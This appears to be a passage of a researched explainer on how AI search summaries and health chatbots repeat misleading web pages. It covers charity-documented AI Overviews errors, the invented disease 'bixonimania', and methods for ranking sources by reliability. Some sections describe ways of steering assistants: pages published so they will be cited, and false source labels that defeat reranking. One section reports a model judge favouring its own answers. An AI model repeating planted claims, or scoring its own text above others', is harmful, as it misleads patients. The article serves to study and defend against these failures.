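A reader would often have no way to notice the problem. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible responses didn't mention the bare assertion, and in 61% of those the model had chosen the false option. A search-grounded assistant does show links, but they may not include the page that misled it.

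Models also accept evidence that should arouse suspicion. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took reports of real randomised trials and replaced the treatment with nonsense words, household objects or poisons. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly summarised the results without mentioning the problem. Prompting them to be sceptical helped only a little. The questions did ask what the supplied studies showed, so following the evidence was partly the right response, but a doctor who read that a household object had lowered blood pressure would also point out that something was wrong.

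False passages seem to do much less harm when they are irrelevant to the question. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, a false passage relevant to the question lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while one on another subject usually changed it by 6 points or less. The style of the false passage made little difference. The greater harm from relevant passages is a problem for search because retrieval software selects pages for relevance.

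Two studies of agents that search for themselves give different impressions of how much ranking matters, but their findings are compatible because only the first compared different positions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that research agents adopted false conclusions at nearly the same rate whether the misleading items were at the front of the search results (66.2%), spread through them (65.5%) or at the back (64.5%). *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that one plausible false page in the top position greatly reduced accuracy, even though the agents could have opened correct pages. The second study also shows that a good page in the search results doesn't protect against a false one if the agent never reads the good page or gives it too little weight.

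### From test questions to real assistants

Amirshahi's percentages are unlikely to match the error rates of ChatGPT or AI Overviews. The researchers selected questions for which convincing wrong pages existed, and most health searches are probably easier. They also put the pages directly into the model's input, skipping the ranking and filtering that a company would apply. All six models have successors, and the researchers used GPT-5 only in the single-page tests.

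Using a model as the judge is a smaller concern. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the same answers, and the two agreed closely, with scores of 0.90 for 2020 and 0.82 for 2021 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But two models can make the same mistakes, and the judge recorded only each answer's conclusion, so it could miss a dangerous detail in an answer that was right overall.

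In audits of real products, about two-thirds of the English-language citations went to institutions, which suggests that the mix of sources is mostly helpful on common topics. The risk is greater when the question is about an obscure remedy, because the only matching pages may come from people selling it.

This gives designers a reason to have the assistant check the whole set of pages before it starts writing. If every page on a supplement comes from a shop, the assistant could search again for a guideline or a hospital page. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* offers some support for this. It found that the amount of research remaining after an agent came across misleading material affected the agent's conclusions far more than the material's rank did.

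If the second search also fails, the assistant might do better to set the pages aside, tell the user that it found no reliable source, and answer cautiously from what it learned in training. Knowing when to do this is difficult, because the harmful pages that misled GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the 2021 tests had also looked credible to NIST's assessors.

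## What wrong health advice have AI search summaries given in practice?

Google's AI Overviews have advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food, which many of them need. They have also listed "normal" liver test results without warning that people with serious liver disease can get them too. British health charities found most of the documented mistakes by searching Google for the conditions they specialise in. Only some of those mistakes seem to come from using an unreliable page.

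The fullest first-hand account is *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a May 2025 report by the Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information. The forum compiled it with the charities Marie Curie and Macmillan Cancer Support. The report stayed private until January 2026, when the Guardian, working with the forum, published an investigation covering some of the same cases.

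### The pancreatic cancer diet

The Overview in the forum's report listed high-fat foods among those people with pancreatic cancer should avoid. Pancreatic Cancer UK objected that the usual recommendation is the opposite. Many patients have to eat high-fat food, including everything on that list, to maintain enough weight for treatment. According to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), experts called the advice "really dangerous". Google replied that some of the newspaper's examples were incomplete screenshots.

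The charities' report doesn't name the pages the AI summary drew on, so it's uncertain why the summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fat. The advice may have come from a wellness site that tells everyone with cancer to cut out fat, or from an accurate page written for other people, such as those with heart disease. Ranking hospitals above commercial publishers would help only in the first case, because a hospital could easily have published the heart disease page. Favouring organisations that specialise in pancreatic cancer would probably help in both cases.

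### Liver blood tests

In the British Liver Trust's example, the question was "What is the normal range for liver blood tests", and the Overview answered with a list of tests and numbers. It cited three American sources and one Indian one. The charity says that differences in national standards could make the figures wrong by up to a factor of ten for a British patient. The ranges were also accurate only for adult men, since normal results vary with sex, age and ethnicity.

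A British hospital page would have supplied more suitable ranges, but the answer would still have needed two warnings. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a reader with normal results could wrongly conclude that a follow-up appointment is unnecessary. Also, 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver, so a reader with abnormal results could wrongly conclude that they have liver disease.

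The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that in January 2026 Google removed the Overviews for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced an Overview two days after the Guardian reported the change. The forum had shown Google its report in July 2025, about six months before the removals.

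Google wouldn't comment on individual removals. It told The Independent that its clinicians had reviewed the examples, and that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. That could be true without answering the charity's objection, because a range published by a respected American hospital might be accurate for adult men but not apply to other patients.

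After the removals, the slightly different searches "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced Overviews, and Google said it was reviewing them. A few hours later, TechCrunch reporters tried the reworded searches and got no Overview, though Google still offered to answer in AI Mode, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). The British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the changes but warned that other wordings might still produce a misleading answer. People can phrase a question about liver tests in hundreds of ways, so removing Overviews one query at a time can't solve the problem.

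### Which mistakes better sources could have prevented

The forum's report covers many other conditions. The next table sorts ten of its cases by likely cause. Most of these causes are inferences, since the charities could see the answers and links but not how Google produced them.

| Topic | Problem with the answer | Likely cause | Would better source weighting have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer diet | Advised against high-fat foods | Unknown | Probably |
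| Liver blood tests | Gave ranges that were right only for adult men | Missing context and foreign sources | Partly |
| Uveal melanoma, a rare eye cancer | Linked to a 2016 article and omitted the UK guidelines | Poor choice of sources | Yes |
| Causes of sarcoma | Suggested that injuries might promote the cancer | Outdated source | Probably |
| Ginger for migraine | Presented ginger as a treatment | Missing context, as the trials were small and old | Partly |
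| Skin reactions to radiotherapy | Described only redness, which is typical of white skin | Missing context | Partly |
| Manic episodes | Gave their length as a week instead of at least a week | Good source misread | No |
| Lyme disease | Linked lasting symptoms to antibiotic resistance | Good source misread | Probably not |
| Progressive multiple sclerosis | Treated two separate diagnoses as successive stages | No page on the exact question | No |
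| The Lullaby Trust, a baby-sleep charity | Invented a partnership with a company that sells baby beds | No source | No |

Better source weighting would probably have prevented three of these mistakes and reduced the damage from three more. The charities were looking for striking failures, so the proportions could be quite different across all AI Overviews.

The multiple sclerosis (MS) case shows what can happen when nobody has published a page on the exact question. Primary and secondary progressive MS have different treatments and outcomes, but the Overview described one as following the other. The MS Society suspected that this order came from the words "primary" and "secondary". The charity then published a web page that answered the question directly, and the Overview became correct. The charity had noticed the mistake only by chance, and it says that charities don't have the staff to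 keep finding and correcting errors this way.

In some cases the system seems not to have accounted for who might be searching. The mental health charity Mind tried "I'm being spied on", a search that someone with psychosis might make. The Overview offered help identifying the spy and advised taking the matter seriously. That advice is reasonable for someone with a stalker but dangerous for someone with delusions. Mind also found an Overview that suggested eating a single 500-calorie meal on some days, which the charity blamed on the amount of poor nutrition content online. But mainstream health sites also describe fasting diets with 500-calorie days, and such a diet is harmful for someone with an eating disorder even when the
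 source is reputable.

Whether advice is considered wrong can also depend on the country. The Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries* describes a search for the symptoms and tests for vaginal cancer in which the AI Overview listed the Pap test. The Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity, called this "completely wrong" because the test looks for cell changes in the cervix before cancer develops. Britain has also replaced the Pap test with a newer one. However, the US National Cancer Institute has included it in its patient information on diagnosing vaginal cancer, so the Overview may have taken it from a highly respected source. When the charity repeated the search, the answer and its sources changed each time, which makes such mistakes hard to reproduce.

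An answer can be good even when its citation is bad. The health company Bupa found that an Overview on vaping cited a dental practice that had copied one of Bupa's articles word for word. The advice was the same, but readers who checked the link would have seen a dentist's website instead of Bupa's, whose clinicians had approved the text.

### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would pick it up. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers not reviewed by a journal) about it. The preprints were obvious jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the stated funding source came from *The Lord of the Rings*, and at least one paper said that its authors had made everything up.

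By April 2024 several chatbots were treating bixonimania, an invented disease, as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and there could hardly be any sources on it except those from the scientists who invented it.

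People who only described their symptoms were at less risk. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots first suggested real causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

She set up the experiment to show how false claims enter training data, but the timing suggests that web search was involved. Companies usually finish collecting a model's training data months before release, and the chatbots were repeating the claims within weeks or months of publication. If the chatbots did use web search, a filter on sources could have helped, though a crude one might have made things worse. A preprint with a university affiliation looks more scholarly than a blog post, so a program that checked only for authors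 and references could have scored it highly.

The preprints also misled some human readers. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited them in a paper in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. Until the retraction, an assistant that trusted peer-reviewed journals would have found apparent confirmation of the disease in that paper.

Models also elaborate on invented conditions that no source describes. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which each fictional patient case contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. The chatbots often explained the made-up term confidently. A one-line warning in the prompt greatly reduced this, so some of the protection has to come from the company's instructions to the model.

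### Pages written to be cited

Companies have a reason to plant claims, because an AI assistant's recommendation can bring in customers. BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed that this can take little effort. He published an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, and within 24 hours both Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating it. Futurism notes that Anthropic's Claude didn't present the claim as true. The method doesn't always work, as a Business Insider journalist tried to displace him with an article of her own and failed.

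In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain also describes AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had posted. Futurism reports that Google's AI answer to searches for the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey used promotional material. Germain also cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. About 44% of the time, it cited a company's own list that ranked the company first. Answers about a product or clinic are easier to influence than answers about a common disease, because fewer hospitals and charities have published competing pages.

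In May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search results to its spam policy. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that sites using such tactics may face action. The harder problem is telling manipulation from helpful publishing. The MS Society wrote a page to change an AI answer, and the Patient Information Forum advises its members on optimising their websites for AI. A supplement company might use much the same methods. The difference is whether the claims are true, which a spam filter is poorly suited to checking.

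### Evidence of harm

People could have seen the bad advice in these cases, but it isn't clear from them whether anyone followed it. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the errors as putting users at risk of harm. It is based on news coverage and doesn't identify a patient who was harmed.

In a survey by the Patient Information Forum, almost half of the members who responded had seen inaccuracies about their subject in AI Overviews, but fewer than one in ten had evidence that misinformation had affected their users. "Affected" could mean anything from a worried phone call to a delayed diagnosis. More than six in ten had lost website traffic since Google launched the feature, and one in ten said this was reducing their income. These members therefore have a financial reason to dislike AI Overviews,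 though this has no bearing on whether Pancreatic Cancer UK is right about diet.

The Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information* cites an industry survey in which seven in ten clinicians said they had corrected misinformation from AI. But clinicians can only correct what patients mention, and a patient falsely reassured by an AI Overview may never make an appointment.

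In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that this lack of evidence is itself a major risk. They begin with a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was later hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment and never retrieved the conversation, so they couldn't establish what it had told him or whether it had searched the web.

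DeVerna and colleagues argue that only the company behind a chatbot can see its exchanges across all users. By contrast, a doctor's advice goes into the patient's notes, a harmful drug leads to reports of side effects, and regulators can look up a misleading advertisement. Chatbot users also have no reason to complain about an answer that is confident and well written. If a chatbot tells a man not to worry about a symptom, he may never connect that answer with a late diagnosis a year later.

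This is a strong argument, although "no record exists outside the platform" is a slight exaggeration. Chatbot users can often reread or export their conversations, and a few take screenshots. The claim fits AI Overviews better, since they can change from one search to the next. Without records, nobody, including Google, can show whether harm is common or rare.

### Proposals for making harm visible

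DeVerna and colleagues want people to have a legal right to their own health conversations with AI systems, so that they can show a doctor what they read. They also want a reporting system modelled on the one for drug side effects, in which companies disclose the worrying exchanges they flag internally. They propose giving independent researchers continuing access to the deployed systems, in every language the systems serve, because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as harm. They acknowledge that this would open up very sensitive data and need careful limits.

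Such a system would reveal patterns that no single doctor could notice, such as several patients making the same dangerous substitution. It wouldn't provide an error rate, because that would require knowing how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. The researchers' access would help determine that number.

Their main proposal on sources is that AI tools treat health questions as a separate, higher-stakes category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. This would have kept out the bixonimania preprints and the hair-transplant promotions. But it wouldn't have stopped an Overview from misstating the length of a manic episode or inventing a partnership for the Lullaby Trust, and it would exclude patients' accounts of living with a disease. The British charities make a narrower request, asking Google to prioritize verified UK sources,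 send critical queries to content the National Health Service has approved, and suspend health summaries in Britain until it has fixed the safety problems.

The charities sent their report to the communications regulator Ofcom and to Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. They have since called on the government to create a national framework for AI-generated health information.

### The German court cases

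German courts have begun to decide when Google is liable for its summaries. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction over an AI Overview that had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The court treated the summary as Google's own statement. Google says Overviews "reflect" what is already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

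Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly. Connor, a reporter for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, writes that the judges rejected this argument because the summary made sense by itself and nothing in it suggested that it was unreliable. Google said it would appeal. The case was about a company's reputation, but DeVerna and colleagues point out that a chatbot also rewrites sources into new statements whenever it answers a health question. They want US lawmakers to adopt the same principle and to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. It is still unsettled whether Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, covers AI answers.

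Plastic surgeons sued in a Frankfurt court over an AI Overview about penis enlargement, which they said misdescribed the operation and damaged their business. They lost because the court found that the disputed statement wasn't misleading when read in full. However, PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges thought a factually wrong Overview could break competition law. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, this gives businesses a way to challenge false AI texts.

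Businesses brought both cases, and they could show a judge the text they had found about themselves or their work. A patient who became ill after following an Overview would have to prove what the Overview contained when they read it and that its advice caused the illness.

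## Can assistants rank health pages by who published them?

Assistants can rank health pages by publisher, and the simplest method takes one multiplication per page. In a small test, it brought more relevant pages to the top but removed few of the misleading ones. It also depends on correct labels, and it ranks patients' accounts lower even when the reader is looking for them.

### Multiplying similarity by reliability

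Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each type of source a reliability prior and multiplied it by the page's similarity to the question:

score = similarity × reliability prior

| Type of source | Reliability prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
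| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The researchers chose these values by judgement and don't claim they are the best. The next table applies them, using invented similarities, to three pages that might compete to answer the pancreatic cancer question.

| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post about eating during chemotherapy | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.328 |
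| Government page on diet and pancreatic cancer | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.549 |
| Government page on healthy eating in general | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |

The forum post would rank first on similarity alone, but it ranks last once the priors are included. A government page's prior is 2.25 times a forum post's, so a forum post ranks higher only if its similarity is more than 2.25 times the government page's. Since similarity can't exceed 1, no forum post can outrank a government page with a similarity above about 0.44.

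That is a good result if the post recommends apricot kernels. But the general page on healthy eating also ranks above the post, and it may well advise eating less fat. If the reader wanted to know which foods still taste normal during chemotherapy, the post was probably the best of the three pages.

The list of types also has no category for hospitals or commercial health publishers, which account for many of the citations found in audits of real products. A developer who filed hospital pages under "organisation report" would rank them slightly below newspapers. Dates don't affect the score, so a withdrawn guideline keeps its high prior. Software that recognises mostly American publishers might label a Spanish health ministry or a small rare-disease charity "unknown", which would rank it below a forum post.

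### What happened to the misleading pages

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried the method on 120 health documents and ten questions about subjects such as vaccine safety and cancer screening. They had written ten of the documents themselves to sound relevant while making false or misleading claims, and had labelled them user-generated or AI-generated. For each question, the software found the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. (Reranking only the top five would have changed their order but not which documents the model read.)

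| Share of the top five | Similarity alone | With reliability priors |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | 48% | 72% |
| Misleading documents | 32% | 28% |

The top-five lists for the ten questions had 50 places. Relevant documents rose from 24 of them to 36, and misleading ones fell from 16 to 14.

The first gain, a higher share of relevant documents, doesn't mean that more of the documents were right. The researchers counted a document as relevant if it matched the topic, whoever published it, so there is no obvious reason why knowing the publisher should raise that share. The most likely explanation is that most of the matching documents happened to come from publishers with high priors. Every question had a misleading document in its top five, yet for at least one question all five counted as relevant. Either some misleading documents counted as relevant, or the two measurements came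 from different runs.

The number of misleading documents fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two, one on cancer screening and one on whether treatments work. The number can rise because the formula lets a document overtake a more similar one, but only if it has a higher prior. Since the misleading documents had priors of 0.40 or less, the ones that moved up must have been user-generated posts overtaking accurate pages labelled AI-generated or unknown. For example, an accurate AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.21, and a misleading forum post with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.24.

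Most of the misleading documents that stayed in the top five probably had little competition. With only 120 documents, the software could quickly run out of authoritative pages on a question, leaving only authoritative pages about other topics. A government page with a similarity of 0.25 scores 0.225, below the 0.246 of a misleading AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.82. The web has far more pages, so this shortage should matter mainly for obscure remedies.

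A wider gap between the priors helped up to a point. On four of the questions, 50% of documents were relevant with similarity alone. This rose to 55% with priors that differed by at most 0.25, and to 80% with the original priors, which differed by at most 0.65. Increasing the maximum difference to 0.89 brought no further improvement. Four questions are too few to determine the best values.

### False labels

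All the misleading documents in the main test had accurate labels, which made the test unusually easy. If someone relabels the AI-generated page above as peer-reviewed, its score rises from 0.246 to 0.779 and it ranks above every page in the pancreatic cancer example. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon report that documents with falsely elevated labels were harder to suppress, and acknowledge that anyone who knows how the system works could avoid the penalty entirely.

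A search product would need to label each page by its publisher. A page's own description of itself is easy to fake. A web address is harder to fake, but it gives everything on a site the same label, including a university's student blogs. Even a correct label can mislead, as with the *Cureus* paper that cited the bixonimania preprints.

Some pages fit two labels. The US government now has an AI chatbot, America.gov. Gounder asked it 37 questions in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* and reports both right and wrong answers. If someone published those answers on a government site, they could get a prior of 0.90 as government-published text or 0.30 as AI-written text.

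Instead of keeping the priors fixed, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried a rule that raises or lowers a page type's prior after each question. The prior for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995, but the feedback came from an answer key that no real assistant would have. No user-generated or AI-generated pages reached the top five in that run, so their priors never changed, and the trial didn't show whether the rule would penalise bad sources.

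*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that scores each source separately and updates the score when users report whether an answer was correct. This could reward a well-moderated patient forum or a careful commercial publisher, which a single trust rating for the whole category can't do. However, the method needs users who can recognise a correct answer, and someone asking whether to take enzyme capsules usually can't.

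### Combining several rankings

Teams in the 2021 TREC health misinformation contest had to find correct pages among a billion. In *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021*, Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022) used keyword matching to select 10,000 pages per question, then ranked those pages separately for usefulness, correctness and credibility.

To rank credibility, the researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 web pages that people had rated. Its inputs were how easy the text was to read, how prominent the page was in the web's network of links, and how many style definitions its code contained, as a sign of design effort. In some versions, the researchers also added a point for sites that appeared in the Health On the Net Foundation's search engine, which they used as a list of approved sites.

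To rank pages by correctness, fact-checking models classified each page as supporting or discouraging the treatment. The software then found the majority position among the top pages and moved down those that disagreed with it. This helps only when most of the top pages are right.

The team merged the rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only a page's position in each list:

score = 1/(60 + usefulness rank) + 1/(60 + correctness rank) + 1/(60 + credibility rank)

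A page that ranks low in one list gains almost nothing from that list, but it keeps its points from the other two. A forum post that ranks first for usefulness and correctness but last for credibility scores 0.033, still higher than the 0.030 for a page that ranks 40th in all three lists. Rank fusion therefore penalizes a good patient account less than multiplying by a prior of 0.40 does.

The contest's organisers scored each system with a measure called compatibility. For every question, they used the assessors' judgements to make an ideal list of helpful pages, best first, and a second list of harmful pages, worst first. Compatibility measures how much a system's results overlap with one of these lists, with more weight on the top positions. In simplified form:

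compatibility = (1 − p) × the sum, over every depth d, of p^(d−1) × (pages shared by the two top-d lists) / d

The number p, which is below 1, sets how quickly the weight falls down the list. If the ideal list is A, B, C and the system returns A, X, B, the shared proportions at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. The final score is compatibility with the helpful list minus compatibility with the harmful one. Subtracting matters because a system can avoid harmful pages by finding nothing useful. One entry scored only 0.022 for harmful pages, but only 0.006 for helpful ones.

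| System | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |
| Three rankings, without the approved sites | 0.093 | 0.094 | −0.001 |
| The same, with the approved sites | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| All ten of the team's models | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.041 |
| Best automatic entry from any team | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |

Ordinary keyword search matched the harmful list better than the helpful one. The second and third rows differ only in the list of approved sites, so comparing them is close to a direct test of such a list. The list improved the result by 0.010. Replacing the three fact-checking models with one of them improved it by another 0.023, so the choice of fact-checker made more difference than the list.

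Zhang and colleagues later scored each of their models separately. The best one judged only whether a page was relevant to the question. It scored 0.053, higher than their combined system and any automatic entry in the contest. Luck may have helped, since they compared ten models on the same 35 questions, but the result counts somewhat against ranking by publisher. It also doesn't show that relevance is enough, because a relevance reranker mostly picked deceptive pages in the tests on GPT-4.1.

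The method's coverage is also weak. The readability formula was built for English. The Health On the Net scheme has closed, so a developer who wanted a current list of approved sites would have to make one.

### Approved sites and licensed collections

An approved list works like a reliability prior of 1 for the sites on it and 0 for all others. Some companies go further and search a closed collection of medical literature instead of the web. In November 2026, Apple launched a research app that it says answers health questions using only trusted medical research (ABC News, *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study*, 2026). Apple's partner, OpenEvidence, makes a search-grounded assistant for doctors. The two companies will study what makes consumers trust such answers and how good the answers are (Pifer Parduhn, *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study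 and app*, 2026).

A product review called *OpenEvidence* reports that, as of April 2026, the company's licensing deals covered the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, Wiley and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. Advertising pays for the service, and people who haven't verified that they work in health care get a limited number of questions a week. A French article with the same name, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that over 950,000 American clinicians had asked the service 271 million questions by June 2026. OpenEvidence's competitors include UpToDate, DynaMed AI and ClinicalKey AI.

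Licences can give an assistant the full text of paywalled articles. A closed collection also largely prevents false labels, since a stranger can't add a page to it.

The best evidence on whether a closed collection improves answers comes from a small, older test. In *Thyro-GenAI*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot on 61 thyroid guidelines and textbooks chosen by a surgeon. Three specialists asked it and three other assistants nine questions about invented patients, then ranked the answers. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), the chatbot averaged 3.0, Perplexity 2.8 and ChatGPT 2.3. All three used the same model, GPT-4o, so the differences came from the sources and the surrounding software. The chosen collection did only slightly better than Perplexity's search of the open web. But Perplexity's references were more relevant (3.1 against 2.7), which Shin and colleagues attribute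 to the limited range of their own collection.

### Conflicting tests of OpenEvidence

Two larger studies from 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. In the first, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search on. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points for accuracy and 38.8 for source quality, while no general model scored above zero for accuracy.

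The figure for source quality is weaker support for licensed collections than it appears, because those doctors saw the answers without citations and had to judge the sources from the wording. The results were similar in a smaller group that did see the citations, although the citations might have revealed which system was which. OpenEvidence ran the survey and supplied the questions, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed it. On questions from HealthBench, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points.

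Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes the second study. Researchers at NYU Langone had twelve doctors judge answers to 100 real clinical questions and found that slightly older general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because it had refused their request to use its software for a competing product. The lead researcher replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required.

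The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's users and say that the NYU team took its questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT. In both studies, the winner was the kind of tool the questioners already used. Doctors may bring different problems to each kind of tool. One doctor whom Spichak interviewed uses OpenEvidence for drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

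An assistant can also misread good sources. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence's answers about medicines. The errors in those answers included a dangerously high dose and misread research. The company has since released new models, according to Bruce's *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026), so all these tests cover earlier versions.

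### What a closed collection leaves out

Many clinical questions have no published answer. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found that OpenEvidence gave a relevant, evidence-based answer to 24% of questions, compared with 2% to 10% for general models. A tool that runs new comparative studies on demand did so for 58%. The models tested are old, but newer models still can't cite studies that haven't been done. In *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025), the best of three evidence collections could support answers to 50.1% of the questions.

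Closed collections can have especially thin coverage of poorer countries. For *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), 11 clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions in the summer of 2025, naming their hospital and country in each question. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. But most of the references were American, none came from the Global South, and the answer about a child with a fever in Kenya left out malaria.

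Benjamin and colleagues also recruited a clinician in India, who couldn't register with an Indian licence number. The researchers did the rating themselves and used a small sample, so the omission of malaria is more informative than the percentages.

Assistants may also have trouble with questions about new treatments. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, ChatGPT was 2.5 times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer about procedures on the heart's tricuspid valve, some of which use recently approved devices. The margin of error runs from 1.02 to 6.14, so the true advantage could be tiny, and the study doesn't establish that the gap arose because the treatments were new.

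A collection can have one layer of consensus guidance and another of newer research. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) describes a long COVID chatbot that combines the two. On 50 questions it averaged 4.31 out of 5, against 4.27 for OpenEvidence. GPT-4o did the scoring, and the difference is too small to matter, but the chatbot at least scored about as well as a much larger product on a condition where the evidence is still changing.

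Strict rules about what to include would reduce coverage of rare diseases most. Shin and colleagues left out journal articles because single studies need further checking, which is reasonable for thyroid disease. But for a disease with a few hundred known patients, case reports may be all that exists. These collections are also poor sources of patients' own accounts, beyond what researchers have gathered in published interviews and surveys.

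### Letting a model judge credibility

A language model could instead read each page and decide whether to pass it on. It could keep a sensible forum post and reject a bad page on a respected site, which a label for the whole publisher can't do. This may work better as a separate step, since Claude Opus 4.5 spotted an impossible statistic far more often when it reviewed the claim alone than when it weighed competing sources.

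Models judge quality differently from doctors, though. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the doctors' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best but not about the order of the rest. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), agreement was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three models' judgments did not solve the problem, as agreement was still only −0.067.

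In that test, models compared answers rather than web pages, so it is only indirect evidence about filtering. But if a model rates text like its own more highly, a filter built on it might let through AI-written health pages too easily. The filter might also reject a new guideline that contradicts the model's training data, or undervalue a publisher in a language the model handles less well.

*OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature, launched in July 2026, in which AI applies the GRADE framework to the medical literature as it answers questions. The feature judges the evidence rather than the publisher, but it gives a model a task that a panel of experts normally does.

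## Can assistants rank health pages by the strength of their evidence?

Assistants can rank research papers by the strength of their evidence. In tests on medical exam questions, this raised accuracy by at most a few points compared with not searching at all. Ordinary health pages are harder to rank this way. PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, labels many papers as trials or reviews, but a hospital page or forum post rarely shows what kind of study its advice is based on. Most methods therefore rank papers, and the assistant writes its answer from those.

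### How META-RAG scores a study

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, borrowed ideas from meta-analysis, the statistical method researchers use to combine the results of several studies. Their software retrieves 15 articles for each question from a set of over four million in PubMed, then ranks them in four steps:

1. It gives each article 1 to 7 points for its place in the evidence hierarchy, and up to one more for being recent.
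2. A language model answers three questions about the study's methods, based on what meta-analysts check, such as randomisation, blinding, complete data and bias. Together with the points, the answers produce a reliability score, r.
3. A model judges whether each article supports a claim, opposes it or is irrelevant to it. A filter then removes articles that add too much disagreement.
4. A model compares the patient in the question with the people, treatment and outcomes in the study, which produces a fit score, T.

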